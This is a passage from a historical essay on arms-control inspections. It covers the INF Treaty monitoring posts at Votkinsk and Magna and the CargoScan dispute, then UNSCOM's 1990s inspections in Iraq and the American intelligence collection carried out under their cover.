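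In late August American negotiators reduced the demand to short-notice inspections at a few sites, with data exchanges and periodic visits. The administration explained that Gorbachev had now agreed to scrap the missiles worldwide, so there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. The argument had some merit, because under a total ban a single SS-20 found anywhere would prove a violation. But the factory at Votkinsk was going to stay open, and any hidden missile would be kept away from declared sites.

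In a speech a week after the signing, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, said more candidly that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets were hiding nothing. He also said that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was "not in our own interests". A copy of the speech is in the CIA's file for *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze thought the United States could accept this gap in verification because a few hidden missiles would be of little military use without tests, trained crews and bases, all of which American intelligence could detect.

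Nitze's speech is good evidence that the transparency–security trade-off affected the treaty's design, since an official defending the treaty had little reason to admit a weakness in it. The United States accepted less certainty about Soviet compliance partly to limit what Soviet visitors could see. Soviet officials had been making a similar choice since 1955, and Americans were less sympathetic to it then.

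The Soviets still got into some American plants. The treaty let ten-person teams visit 31 American sites and 130 Soviet ones to count missiles, watch crews destroy them and confirm that bases had closed. The Americans held practice inspections at every site the Soviets could visit, and Harahan's list of these includes a Martin Marietta facility.

### How the factory posts worked

Starting in July 1988, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other, day and night, for three to thirteen years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

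At Votkinsk, the American inspectors first checked whether a departing truck or railcar was big enough to hold a banned missile. If it was, they could look inside and measure the cargo. If the cargo was a missile in a canister, they measured the canister. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have the Soviets take off the end of its canister to let them see inside. The treaty also allowed them an X-ray machine to check the others, but it took almost two years to get one working, and in the first weeks the inspectors had only tape measures and a shed.

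The rules also controlled what the inspectors took home. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement, and the inspectors recorded the results on agreed forms, with an original for each side. Before inspections began, the two governments had agreed which cameras and measuring tools inspectors could carry, and that they could also have a notebook, a torch and a compass. This was managed access with most of the limits set in advance, so the host knew roughly what the inspectors would see and could move anything sensitive out of the way.

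The Soviet inspectors were posted outside Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah. The plant had stopped making rocket motors for the Pershing II in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, but the United States chose it for the sake of reciprocity. It was still a working rocket-motor plant, with 400 to 500 vehicles coming and going each week. Any vehicle carrying cargo as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, had to leave by a special road past the Soviet post.

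The two posts had very different equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans had an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviets measured vehicles with a striped pole. The Soviets could learn very little about compliance at Magna because the plant had already stopped making the banned motors, so most of what they learned there was probably collateral information. However, their simple equipment does not suggest an ambitious collection effort.

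The host country built the inspectors' permanent housing, and the inspecting country paid for it. The Americans first lived in the city of Votkinsk. In the spring of 1989 they moved to three dormitories on a 2.5-acre compound, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. Soviet workers had built the dormitories, so the residents had good reason to wonder whether they contained hidden microphones. The Soviets moved to a new $1.6 million apartment complex in West Jordan, Utah, with a swimming pool, a spa and a tennis court.

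### Attachés, chefs and interpreters

The On-Site Inspection Agency had less than five months to recruit and train its staff. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been an army attaché in the Soviet Union and led the liaison mission in East Germany. Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, who took turns commanding at Votkinsk, had both been military attachés in Moscow.

An attaché is an openly accredited officer whose work includes reporting on the host's armed forces. Soviet counterintelligence had presumably watched both colonels before and would have assumed they were observant.

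Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were civilians. The Pentagon task force that planned the agency had recommended using contractors, partly to limit the number of government staff. Hughes Technical Services, part of the Hughes Aircraft Company, supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. They included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical staff and chefs. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, described the routine in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists. All the inspectors took turns working twelve-hour shifts, watching traffic leave the plant.

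The Defense Intelligence College organised the agency's training courses, where treaty negotiators and Soviet specialists taught. Inspection teams then received their final instructions and equipment at American air bases in West Germany or Japan. Much less is publicly known about what inspectors told intelligence officers after returning home. The agency collected the measurements, but other parts of the government analysed Soviet compliance, so the agency had to pass information to them. After the first round of inspections, in 1988, Lajoie said that the United States now had "more knowledge about Soviet forces". He presented this as a benefit because it might make the relationship more predictable.

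Inspectors had limited freedom outside work. The Americans could travel up to 50 kilometres from Votkinsk, but only with permission and a Soviet escort. Sanders wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead and that the Soviets, and later the Russians, often refused. She still attended Easter services and dined with officials at a country house. The Soviets in Utah went to sports events and spoke to clubs and church groups, always with American escorts, but they were not allowed to visit private homes.

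The Soviet Defence Ministry hired a group of young women who had just graduated in languages to handle the American inspectors, who were mostly men. At least half a dozen couples married, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

A counterintelligence officer would worry about any of these relationships, because an interpreter employed by the host's defence ministry could be pressured to report on her boyfriend, and he could be pressured to protect her. Washington was already nervous about such contacts. In the spring of 1987 the Senate urged Shultz to cancel his trip because of an espionage scare over the Marine guards at the US embassy in Moscow, although the National Security Archive writes that the case rested on coerced false confessions. The marriages are not evidence that anyone passed on secrets. Some would probably have taken place without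 KGB involvement, because 30 mostly male foreigners spent years alongside a group of recent graduates.

### What is known about counterintelligence

One of the agency's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence. The FBI's director chose Edward Curran, a senior agent, for the post. The most detailed account of his office's work comes from Scott Ritter, who later became a weapons inspector in Iraq. Ritter published it in Truthdig thirty years afterwards as a tribute to Englund. It is one participant's testimony, and it misdates the start of the inspections by a year.

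Ritter writes that he volunteered for Curran's office knowing almost nothing about counterintelligence. He proposed random lie-detector tests for everyone assigned to Votkinsk, and three extra posts there for counterintelligence officers, who would serve in rotation. The secretary of defence approved the plan. Englund was furious when he returned from negotiating with the Soviets, and called the plan lunacy.

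According to Ritter, Lajoie settled the argument by agreeing to take one polygraph test himself and then quietly ending the programme. The three posts remained, but Englund would choose the officers, who would work for him. Englund then took Ritter to Votkinsk in June 1988 as the advance party's counterintelligence officer and told him to keep "your eyes open, your mouth shut and your brain on". Ritter writes that he spent the next ten days learning as much as he could about monitoring, the town and the plant.

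Harahan confirms Curran's position and Ritter's presence at Votkinsk. But he lists Ritter and Stuart O'Neill among the officers who kept track of monitoring equipment, while Ritter describes both himself and O'Neill as counterintelligence staff. They may have done both jobs. If Ritter is right, the Soviets were hosting counterintelligence officers whom the official history presents as equipment staff. Ritter says their purpose was to protect inspectors from recruitment, which is defensive work, but an officer told to watch his surroundings outside a missile plant will also learn things that have little to do with protection.

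The FBI was responsible for counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States. Ritter's job included talking to its Salt Lake City office about how each side was treating the other's inspectors. All employees and managers at the Hercules plant in Magna received training in the treaty and in security precautions. The Soviets flew in a prefabricated building and two booths for their post, and American officials inspected the structures at the airport before they were trucked to the plant. Before the first Soviet teams arrived, American crews had rehearsed inspections at all 31 sites, with the visitors speaking Russian. The rehearsals trained the inspectors and showed each base what an inspection would reveal.

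Lajoie told reporters in Utah that escorts would make sure the Soviets did what they had to, "but no more". Both Ritter's account and the official history describe precautions, and neither Ritter nor Lajoie reports that a Soviet inspector was caught spying or that an American one was recruited. Successful recruitments would be very unlikely to appear in a memorial article or a public interview, so their absence is only weak reassurance.

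### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans wanted to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to inspect the missiles they could not open. A cable would pull a railcar through a building where the machine would X-ray the car and the missile canister inside. Inspectors would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage in the image to tell an SS-20 from a legal SS-25.

The inspectors needed to know only the stage's length and diameter, but an X-ray that can find the ends of a stage inside a missile may also show how its engineers put it together. Lifflander (2015), one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about the design details the X-ray machine might reveal and about what its powerful beam would do to solid rocket fuel. The treaty did not ban the SS-25, one of the most modern Soviet missiles, so almost everything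 else an image showed was collateral information about a weapon that might one day be aimed at the United States.

The X-ray machine was late. Ritter blames most of the delay on the Americans, who were slow to provide technical documents and prepare the equipment. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as a reason to abandon it. The two governments signed a detailed agreement on the monitoring equipment in December 1989, workers installed the X-ray source in January, and American experts declared the system ready.

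The Soviets disagreed, and in late February 1990 they objected to storing data on magnetic tape, to the procedures for operating the machine jointly and to the X-ray safety arrangements. The objection to tape was probably the most important for secrecy. Analysts in Washington could study a recording for years, with better equipment than anyone had at Votkinsk, instead of relying on what an inspector remembered from a screen.

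On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it and asked to X-ray it, but the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to move it into a building on the American compound, where they watched it together for more than a week. According to Lifflander, the guards put down their rifles and the Americans tossed a foam football around. The plant faced $27,000 in fines for late delivery, and its officials suggested, half joking, that the Americans might help pay.

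On 9 March the Soviets said they were taking the missile away. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights and asked them to open the canister. They opened it, and the inspectors saw three stages by torchlight, which suggested an SS-25. The car then left without being X-rayed, and two more missiles followed the same day after only a manual inspection.

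James Baker, the secretary of state, protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, his Soviet counterpart. Participants disagree about how strongly the Americans complained at Votkinsk. Ritter writes that the inspectors called the Soviet actions treaty violations, while Lifflander remembers the official word as "ambiguity". The Soviets had let the Americans look directly at one missile, which makes it unlikely that they were hiding an SS-20 in that canister and supports the explanation that they objected to the machine rather than the check. The inspection of the other two missiles proved less, because an SS-20 canister looked so similar from the outside.

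Delegations from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at Votkinsk, and the Soviets agreed to let the system operate. By the end of March the Americans were X-raying missiles. Harahan reports that the settlement included technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns while keeping the machine within the December agreement, but he does not identify them. The February objections suggest that the changes dealt with recordings, joint operation and safety. Without the details, it is impossible to tell how much less CargoScan revealed after the compromise, or whether the Soviets got a real limit on the images or mainly the reassurance of having a say in how the machine worked.

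An ideal device would have reported only whether the second stage was the banned length, which is the idea behind an information barrier. The Soviet preference for opening the canister is a bit surprising, because it let foreign officers see the missile. But the host could control how long they looked and from where, and they could see only the missile's exterior.

### What each side learned, and why the posts lasted

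The Americans' most valuable collateral information was probably the number of SS-25s leaving the factory. The INF Treaty did not limit that missile, but inspectors who logged every departing railcar could calculate how fast the Soviet Union was building it. They could also learn how crews packed and moved it. Washington may already have had an estimate from satellites and other sources, but inspectors at the gate could count the missiles directly. After the START treaty, which limited intercontinental missiles, took effect in December 1994, the same count was used to check compliance.

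Living in Votkinsk taught the Americans other things. Sanders, a nurse, studied the local medical system to plan for emergencies and wrote up her opinions of it. This was sensible preparation, but a first-hand report on hospitals in a closed Soviet city would also have been useful to an intelligence analyst. In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders gave Ritter the job of hunting Iraq's Scud missiles, partly because his time at Votkinsk, where the Soviets had made Scuds, had earned him a reputation as a missile expert that he says he did not deserve.

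Soviet inspectors at Magna could observe the rhythm of work at a rocket-motor plant, the size of its larger shipments and the security around it. They also examined motors that had nothing to do with the Pershing II. A photograph in Harahan's history shows them in anti-static suits beside one that had just left the plant. This gave them some knowledge of American industry, but from outside the fence they could not see how workers mixed the fuel or shaped the motors.

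Neither side seems to have considered these losses large enough to give up the treaty. The Soviet leaders had accepted it largely to remove the American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The Americans wanted to be sure that the SS-20 was gone. Compared with those gains, revealing a production count or the outside of a rocket motor was a small loss. Each government also had inspectors at the other's factory and knew that they would probably face any new restriction it imposed on the other side's inspectors. Soviet officials at Votkinsk regularly brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet inspectors in Utah.

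The treaty provided a way to end the monitoring early. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one, the right to inspect would lapse at both posts until assembly resumed. To remove the Americans, Moscow would have had to stop making the SS-25, and it evidently preferred to keep making the missile and accept the inspectors. The two governments also had a joint commission in Geneva for disputes, and colonels at the sites met often enough to settle many of the small ones.

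The INF posts closed on 31 May 2001, when the thirteen-year inspection period ended, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, which did not allow X-rays, so they measured and looked into each canister instead and recorded a unique identifying mark on every missile. Russia's right to set up a similar post at a plant in Promontory, Utah, had ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile assembled there. In 2007 the agency was still sending up to 30 monitors to Votkinsk, while Russia had none at an American factory.

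## UN weapons inspectors and American intelligence in Iraq, 1991–1999

In 1991 two of the American inspectors from Votkinsk, Douglas Englund and Scott Ritter, joined a much harder inspection effort in Iraq. After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry it out. The INF Treaty had given the United States and the Soviet Union the same rights at each other's factory, so both had a reason to behave, but Iraq had no inspectors in anyone else's country.

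Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and every missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It had fifteen days to declare what it held. UNSCOM would check the declaration, look for anything Iraq had left out and destroy it, while the IAEA did the nuclear work with UNSCOM's help. The commission's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, points out in *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) that he reported directly to the Security Council rather than to the UN secretary-general, an arrangement with no precedent at the UN.

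The Council put no limits on Iraq's conventional forces because it wanted to preserve a balance of power in the region. The position of a tank division, or the name of the officer guarding Saddam Hussein's bedroom, was therefore collateral information. The United States badly wanted such information because its forces in the Gulf might have to bomb Iraq and because the CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam.

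### Borrowed experts and borrowed pictures

UNSCOM soon learned that Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons program, though its founders had expected to check a roughly honest declaration. In the summer of 1991, a team under David Kay, an American, climbed a water tower at an Iraqi base and saw trucks slipping out of the back gate. The inspectors chased the trucks and photographed their cargo of uranium enrichment equipment. Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) shows this and a second raid that September, when Kay's team found plans for a nuclear weapon and spent four days trapped in a Baghdad car park.

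Finding hidden weapons takes aerial photographs, intercepted messages and people who can interpret them, and the UN had none of these. Kay told Frontline he doubted he would have found anything without satellite pictures and other intelligence. Governments provided both equipment and staff. A former UNSCOM official recalled in the United Nations interview that the protective suits came from France, the computers from Britain, the helicopter support from Germany and the laboratory equipment from the United States.

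In *Scott Ritter* (1998), a Yale-UN Oral History interview, Ritter explained how UNSCOM used American intelligence. He gave the interview two months after resigning, before newspapers had published most of the details. UNSCOM chose sites for an American U-2 to photograph and sent the list to the State Department, which passed it to the Pentagon. The U-2 flew from Saudi Arabia, and its film went to Washington, where American analysts developed it and sent prints and written reports to New York. The United States paid for everything and saw every picture first, including whatever lay beside the sites UNSCOM had asked about.

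Inspectors gathered in Bahrain before each mission. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office there called Gateway, which gave inspectors secret briefings on their way into Iraq and debriefed them on their way out. The four governments sent the debriefings to their capitals for analysis. Gateway was an open secret. It stood across a lagoon from the Iraqi embassy, and the inspector Scott Ritter assumed that the Russian, French and Chinese inspectors who passed through were describing it to their own governments.

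All inspectors signed an agreement not to report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ritter, whose salary the Pentagon paid from July 1995, said that every inspector on loan from a government reported anyway, as did many of the academics and engineers. Ekéus dealt with this by approving some of the reporting in advance, so that nobody had to break the rule. Ritter's harshest claim was that Russian embassy officials in Baghdad questioned Russian inspectors during missions and then briefed Tariq Aziz, Saddam's deputy prime minister. He may have exaggerated, because he blamed Moscow for protecting Iraq, but he also praised individual Russian colleagues and readily admitted that his own government did the same kind of thing.

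The most sensitive help came from Israel. American rules on sharing another country's secrets had kept Israeli reports on Iraq from reaching UNSCOM, so in 1994 Ekéus let Ritter approach Israeli military intelligence directly. According to Ritter, Ekéus told him, "If this gets out, we're dead." From 1995, with Washington's approval, Ritter took rolls of U-2 film to Israel, where specialists experienced in finding mobile targets helped interpret them. In return, Israel gained access it would not normally have had to American photographs of an enemy country.

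### Weapons hidden by bodyguards

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. He had commanded the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, and he revealed that it was also hiding Iraq's weapons programmes from the UN. Ritter later learned that Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, ran the concealment through small cells that did not know about one another and could call on the Special Republican Guard, an elite military force, for trucks and soldiers.

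Compliance information was almost impossible to separate from collateral information. Suppose UNSCOM had heard that the Special Republican Guard lent three trucks and fifteen soldiers to move forbidden documents. To test the report, inspectors would have had to learn the Guard's normal duties, look for unusual activity and read its logbooks. This would also have taught them a great deal about how the Guard protected the president. Ritter said there was "no doubt" that his teams had learned many things unrelated to arms control and that governments would value this information.

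Ritter's interviewer read him a list of Iraqi complaints, which accused the inspectors of examining maps of unit movements, encryption methods, telephone networks, the duties of special military units and the functions of individual buildings. "I did everything they said there," Ritter replied, "and I did more." He disputed only the claim about his motive, saying that he was trying to find weapons.

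UNSCOM accepted some forms of managed access. At the defence ministry in March 1998, Ritter agreed to keep his team out of the offices of the minister and the chief of staff, and to send only three people into another sensitive area. He also kept his full reports out of UNSCOM's shared files, for fear that French colleagues would pass them to Paris. This kept Iraq's secrets from governments that were fairly friendly to it. But with the chairman's approval, he took the same material to experts in Israel, the United States and Britain, the three countries Saddam had most reason to fear.

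In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated stricter rules for inspecting Saddam's palaces, including a requirement that diplomats accompany the inspectors. Ritter thought the rules made those visits worthless. He said the Iraqis needed about fifteen minutes to clear a building and would now have at least two days. Ritter had a stake in the matter because the agreement restricted his own work, but the problem was real, since guards who had time to remove the president's papers also had time to remove anything else.

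### UNSCOM's own eavesdropping, 1996–1998

Accounts of the spying scandal often treat three separate operations as one. In the earliest, UNSCOM itself listened to Iraqi radio traffic. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that Ritter asked the Israelis in 1995 for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekéus approved the first "special collection missions" in 1996.

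The plan was to provoke the Iraqis and watch how they reacted. An inspection team would arrive unannounced at a suspicious site. A U-2 photographed any vehicles that left, while other inspectors recorded the guards' radio traffic. They intercepted messages from the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and the Iraqi office that dealt with UNSCOM. Some messages were clearly relevant to Iraq's compliance because they warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming or told staff to hide things.

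UNSCOM could not decode its recordings of Iraqi conversations, so inspectors carried them to Britain, Israel and later the United States. The transcripts came back too late to catch anyone in the act, but they showed how the Iraqis hid things. Time reported that British analysts had grown tired of thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 percent of it useless.

Ekéus and a small group of inspectors knew about the scanners. Ekéus said that in early 1997 he had told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. But he did not see everything his inspectors collected. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* quotes a memo that Ekéus gave the director of the CIA in September 1996, complaining that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data" from three missions. The CIA was apparently withholding UNSCOM's recordings from it well before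 the CIA took over the system.

The evidence for this operation is very good. American and UN officials confirmed it, Ritter described it publicly, and Ekéus's memo dates from the time. Ekéus told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that UN inspectors had controlled the programme, but he would not discuss how it worked. Lippman and Gellman say Israel supplied the equipment, while Lynch and Frontline say the Americans did. Both countries may have contributed.

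### The American takeover, 1998

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, replaced Ekéus in 1997. By the end of that year he and his colleagues worried that Iraqi soldiers might search an inspector and find a scanner in his backpack. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic receivers. According to Time, officers from the Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid the devices in ordinary-looking objects. The receivers sent Iraqi messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, at Fort Meade, Maryland.

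The new equipment let the NSA, rather than the inspectors, choose what to collect. Inspectors had carried the scanners to places that mattered to an inspection, but the automatic receivers followed only the frequencies that interested the NSA. The NSA decoded the messages, kept what it wanted and sent extracts to UNSCOM, whereas the Israelis had provided complete transcripts. Only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could read the extracts. Weiner (1999) reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the system.

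American officials told Lippman and Gellman that they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to disarmament. They acknowledged keeping other material, some of which might have helped to destabilise Saddam, but said it had been of little use. UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to Fort Meade to see the raw intercepts.

Ritter says the United States pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the information. American officials said they were protecting the inspectors. Ritter had a grievance against Washington, which cut him off from the intercepts at the same time, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had given secrets to Israel. But the inspectors were also in real danger, since Iraqi guards had pointed loaded guns at Ritter's team in September 1997. That danger explains why the Americans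 wanted a machine that nobody had to carry, but not why UNSCOM then received extracts instead of full transcripts.

The takeover is nearly as well documented as the scanners, because American officials confirmed it while defending themselves. Butler told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed the operation to the Americans. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' account, unless he meant he had never formally given up authority over it. It is less clear when the eavesdropping stopped. Time reported that the inspectors took the devices away in their baggage in December 1998, while Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring had continued.

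### Antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM used video cameras to monitor Iraqi factories that could make banned weapons. Someone had to drive out to each camera to change the tapes and batteries. In 1996 UNSCOM accepted an American offer to build radio relays that would send the pictures straight to its Baghdad headquarters.

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the technicians who installed the relays had been American intelligence officers. According to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they had hidden antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had little to do with banned weapons. The intelligence went to the United States, and UNSCOM got nothing from it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the spying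 lasted three years, according to the Post, and that at least two technicians who ran the cameras worked for the CIA.

If the report is right, the antennas are the clearest case of collateral collection in Iraq, because they served only the United States. Ekéus had approved the scanners for a purpose within UNSCOM's mandate, and the 1998 receivers at least produced some information for UNSCOM. Any UNSCOM official who promised the Iraqis that a relay carried only pictures would also have been giving a false assurance in good faith.

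The evidence for the antenna operation is weaker than for the other two. The Post relied on unnamed officials and on documents. The White House would not discuss whether the operation had been hidden from UNSCOM, and Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had known nothing about it. Their ignorance is not evidence against the story, since such an operation would have been hidden from them. Ekéus told Frontline that the operation was wrong and a "fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

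Ritter told Frontline that he once took suspicions about secret American activity to Duelfer, who said he could not discuss it and warned that looking into it further could get Ritter into trouble with the FBI. This supports the idea that Washington was hiding something from the inspectors, but Ritter did not say what he had found. The antennas probably existed, given the detail in the report and the careful wording of the White House response, but no official has confirmed them in any of these accounts.

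### Denials and admissions

The scandal broke on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's security forces. Gellman's article for the Post relied on people close to Annan, who said he was alarmed and had "convincing evidence" that inspectors had helped the Americans collect intelligence for use against the Iraqi government. One adviser said the UN could not take part in an operation to overthrow a member state.

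Annan's spokesman denied this the same day. He told reporters that Annan had "no evidence of any kind" and had heard only rumours, and that the charges, if true, would damage the UN's disarmament work everywhere (United Nations, 1999). The denial is not very convincing, because another adviser had told Gellman that Annan wanted the press to report the story so that he could avoid a fight with Washington himself. But the people behind the original claim also had a motive, since Annan's circle wanted Butler to resign and a spying scandal would help force him out.

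Butler told reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody," according to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. The State Department's spokesman gave a narrower denial, saying that the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that this did not rule out collecting information to find weapons and then using it against the regime.

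Two days later American officials confirmed most of the story. They said that the Security Council had told governments to help UNSCOM, that UNSCOM had asked for the eavesdropping, and that anything else they learned was a bonus. They blamed Iraq for having the same people hide weapons and guard the president. A White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq", and an intelligence official asked whether analysts were supposed to ignore what they heard.

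The officials' defence has some merit for the scanners. UNSCOM had a mandate to find hidden weapons, and anyone listening to the people hiding them would also hear about Saddam's security. The defence is weaker for 1998, when Washington gave itself sole power to decide which information was relevant, and it fails entirely for the antennas. In March, a White House spokesman nevertheless said that everything the United States did had been to support UNSCOM, and that it had not used intelligence gathered for the inspectors to pursue regime change.

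### Did inspections help to choose bombing targets?

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, called Operation Desert Fox, after Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The official aim was to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and threaten its neighbours.

William Arkin, a military analyst, obtained the list of 100 targets. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he counted 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and 49 connected with the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and guards' barracks. The planners had put 18 of the regime targets in a category called "WMD security" (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction), including barracks and headquarters of the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. Bombs or missiles hit all 18.

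Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the target folders that pilots and missile crews used. He had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, which makes him the best source for the claim. But he named none of them on this point and quoted no document showing that any detail passed from an inspection file to a target folder.

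Ritter based his argument on a single site, a barracks in Tikrit. The bombs had hit the places where a commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and Ritter said only his inspectors could have known about those rooms. Other possible sources weaken this argument. Hussein Kamel had commanded Saddam's guards, and the CIA had questioned him in Jordan. The Americans also had satellites, the 1998 intercepts and other defectors. Butler told Frontline that he strongly doubted the Pentagon would rely on any one source for something so serious.

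American officials conceded more than Butler did. They told Time that the devices planted in 1998 had recorded details about possible bombing targets, and described the help as moderate. They were referring to the intercepts, not the inspectors' own notes, but the Americans had installed the devices under UNSCOM's cover.

Information obtained through UNSCOM therefore likely helped with at least some of the targeting. Nobody has shown that it was essential, or that any particular bomb would have missed without it. Whether it was essential may not have mattered much to Iraq, because its officials had complained that inspectors were studying the functions of individual buildings, and missiles later hit buildings individually.

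### What Saddam was protecting

After invading Iraq in 2003, the Americans found no stockpiles of banned weapons. If Saddam had so little left to hide, why did he obstruct inspectors for years when doing so greatly harmed his country?

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was mainly protecting the organisations that kept him alive. He draws on recordings and papers that American forces captured after the invasion. In one recording, probably from 13 June 1996, Saddam and his commanders discuss the inspections and American plans to prolong sanctions. The Security Council had demanded access for UNSCOM the day before. The inspectors had recently begun to pursue the Special Security Organization, and the CIA was backing a coup attempt that failed that month. Ritter later claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq at the time and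 might have organised the coup. CBS News notes that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

Saddam had good information about the inspectors. Koblentz cites evidence that Iraq listened to their supposedly secure phone calls and obtained copies of their faxes. By early 1998 at the latest, the Iraqis knew that Israel was helping UNSCOM. A leader who knew that his enemies' intelligence services were studying his bodyguards had a rational reason to want the inspectors out.

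The better-known explanation is that Saddam had got rid of the weapons but wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he might still have some, a bluff often called deterrence by doubt. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, finds this plausible based on Saddam's interviews with the FBI after his capture. In one, he said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors.

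The recordings are probably better evidence than the interviews. Saddam made the recorded remarks to his own officials during the dispute. He spoke to the FBI as a prisoner, and might have preferred to be remembered as a strategist rather than a man afraid of assassination. But he may also have tailored the recorded remarks to the officials who were listening.

The pattern of obstruction also supports Koblentz's explanation. The worst confrontations of the late 1990s came when inspectors approached palaces, guards' barracks and security offices, whereas a leader who only wanted to create doubt could have blocked them at any factory. The explanation fits the early 1990s less well, because Iraq was then hiding weapons equipment and documents.

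The two motives could have worked together. Saddam may have kept inspectors out of particular buildings because he feared for his safety, and may not have tried harder to remove the doubts this created because he feared Iran. He also had less and less to gain from cooperating. The Security Council had originally promised to lift its oil embargo once Iraq disarmed. But in a talk summarised in The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), Ritter recalled that Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had said in March 1997 that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. Scholars have since used the Iraqi case to test formal theories of why states refuse inspections.

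### The end of UNSCOM and the rules for its successor

The inspections had ended before the spying reports appeared in January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left just before the December bombing. The spying reports then made it very hard for UNSCOM to return. Russia, which already wanted Butler out, now called for the commission's abolition, and on 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

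Former colleagues disagreed about who had destroyed UNSCOM. Kay said that Iraq had undermined it by hiding weapons and that Ritter had completed its destruction by talking. Ritter said that the United States had destroyed it. Iraq's obstruction came first and would have been a serious problem even if every inspector had been completely independent. But when Iraq was accused of inventing excuses, it could truthfully point to the American operations, and its friends on the Security Council had a reason to accept that answer.

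In March 1999 a UN panel recommended inspections that were, if anything, more intrusive than before. It also recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring be used only to carry out Security Council resolutions. The recommendations were notable because 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. Its staff were UN employees, as SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* notes. UNSCOM had at first asked governments for money and people, but from the mid-1990s Iraqi oil sales under UN supervision paid for inspections, so the UN could now afford its own staff. Inspectors on the UN payroll could still talk to their former employers, but they no longer depended on them for their salaries.

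Governments also argued about who could join the new commission. Annan wanted Ekéus to lead it, but the Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia objected to him and to any role for former UNSCOM staff. Excluding former staff would have removed people with ties to American intelligence, but also many of those who knew the most about Iraq's weapons. The job went to Hans Blix, who started in March 2000 and, according to The Washington Institute, resisted pressure to exclude experienced specialists.

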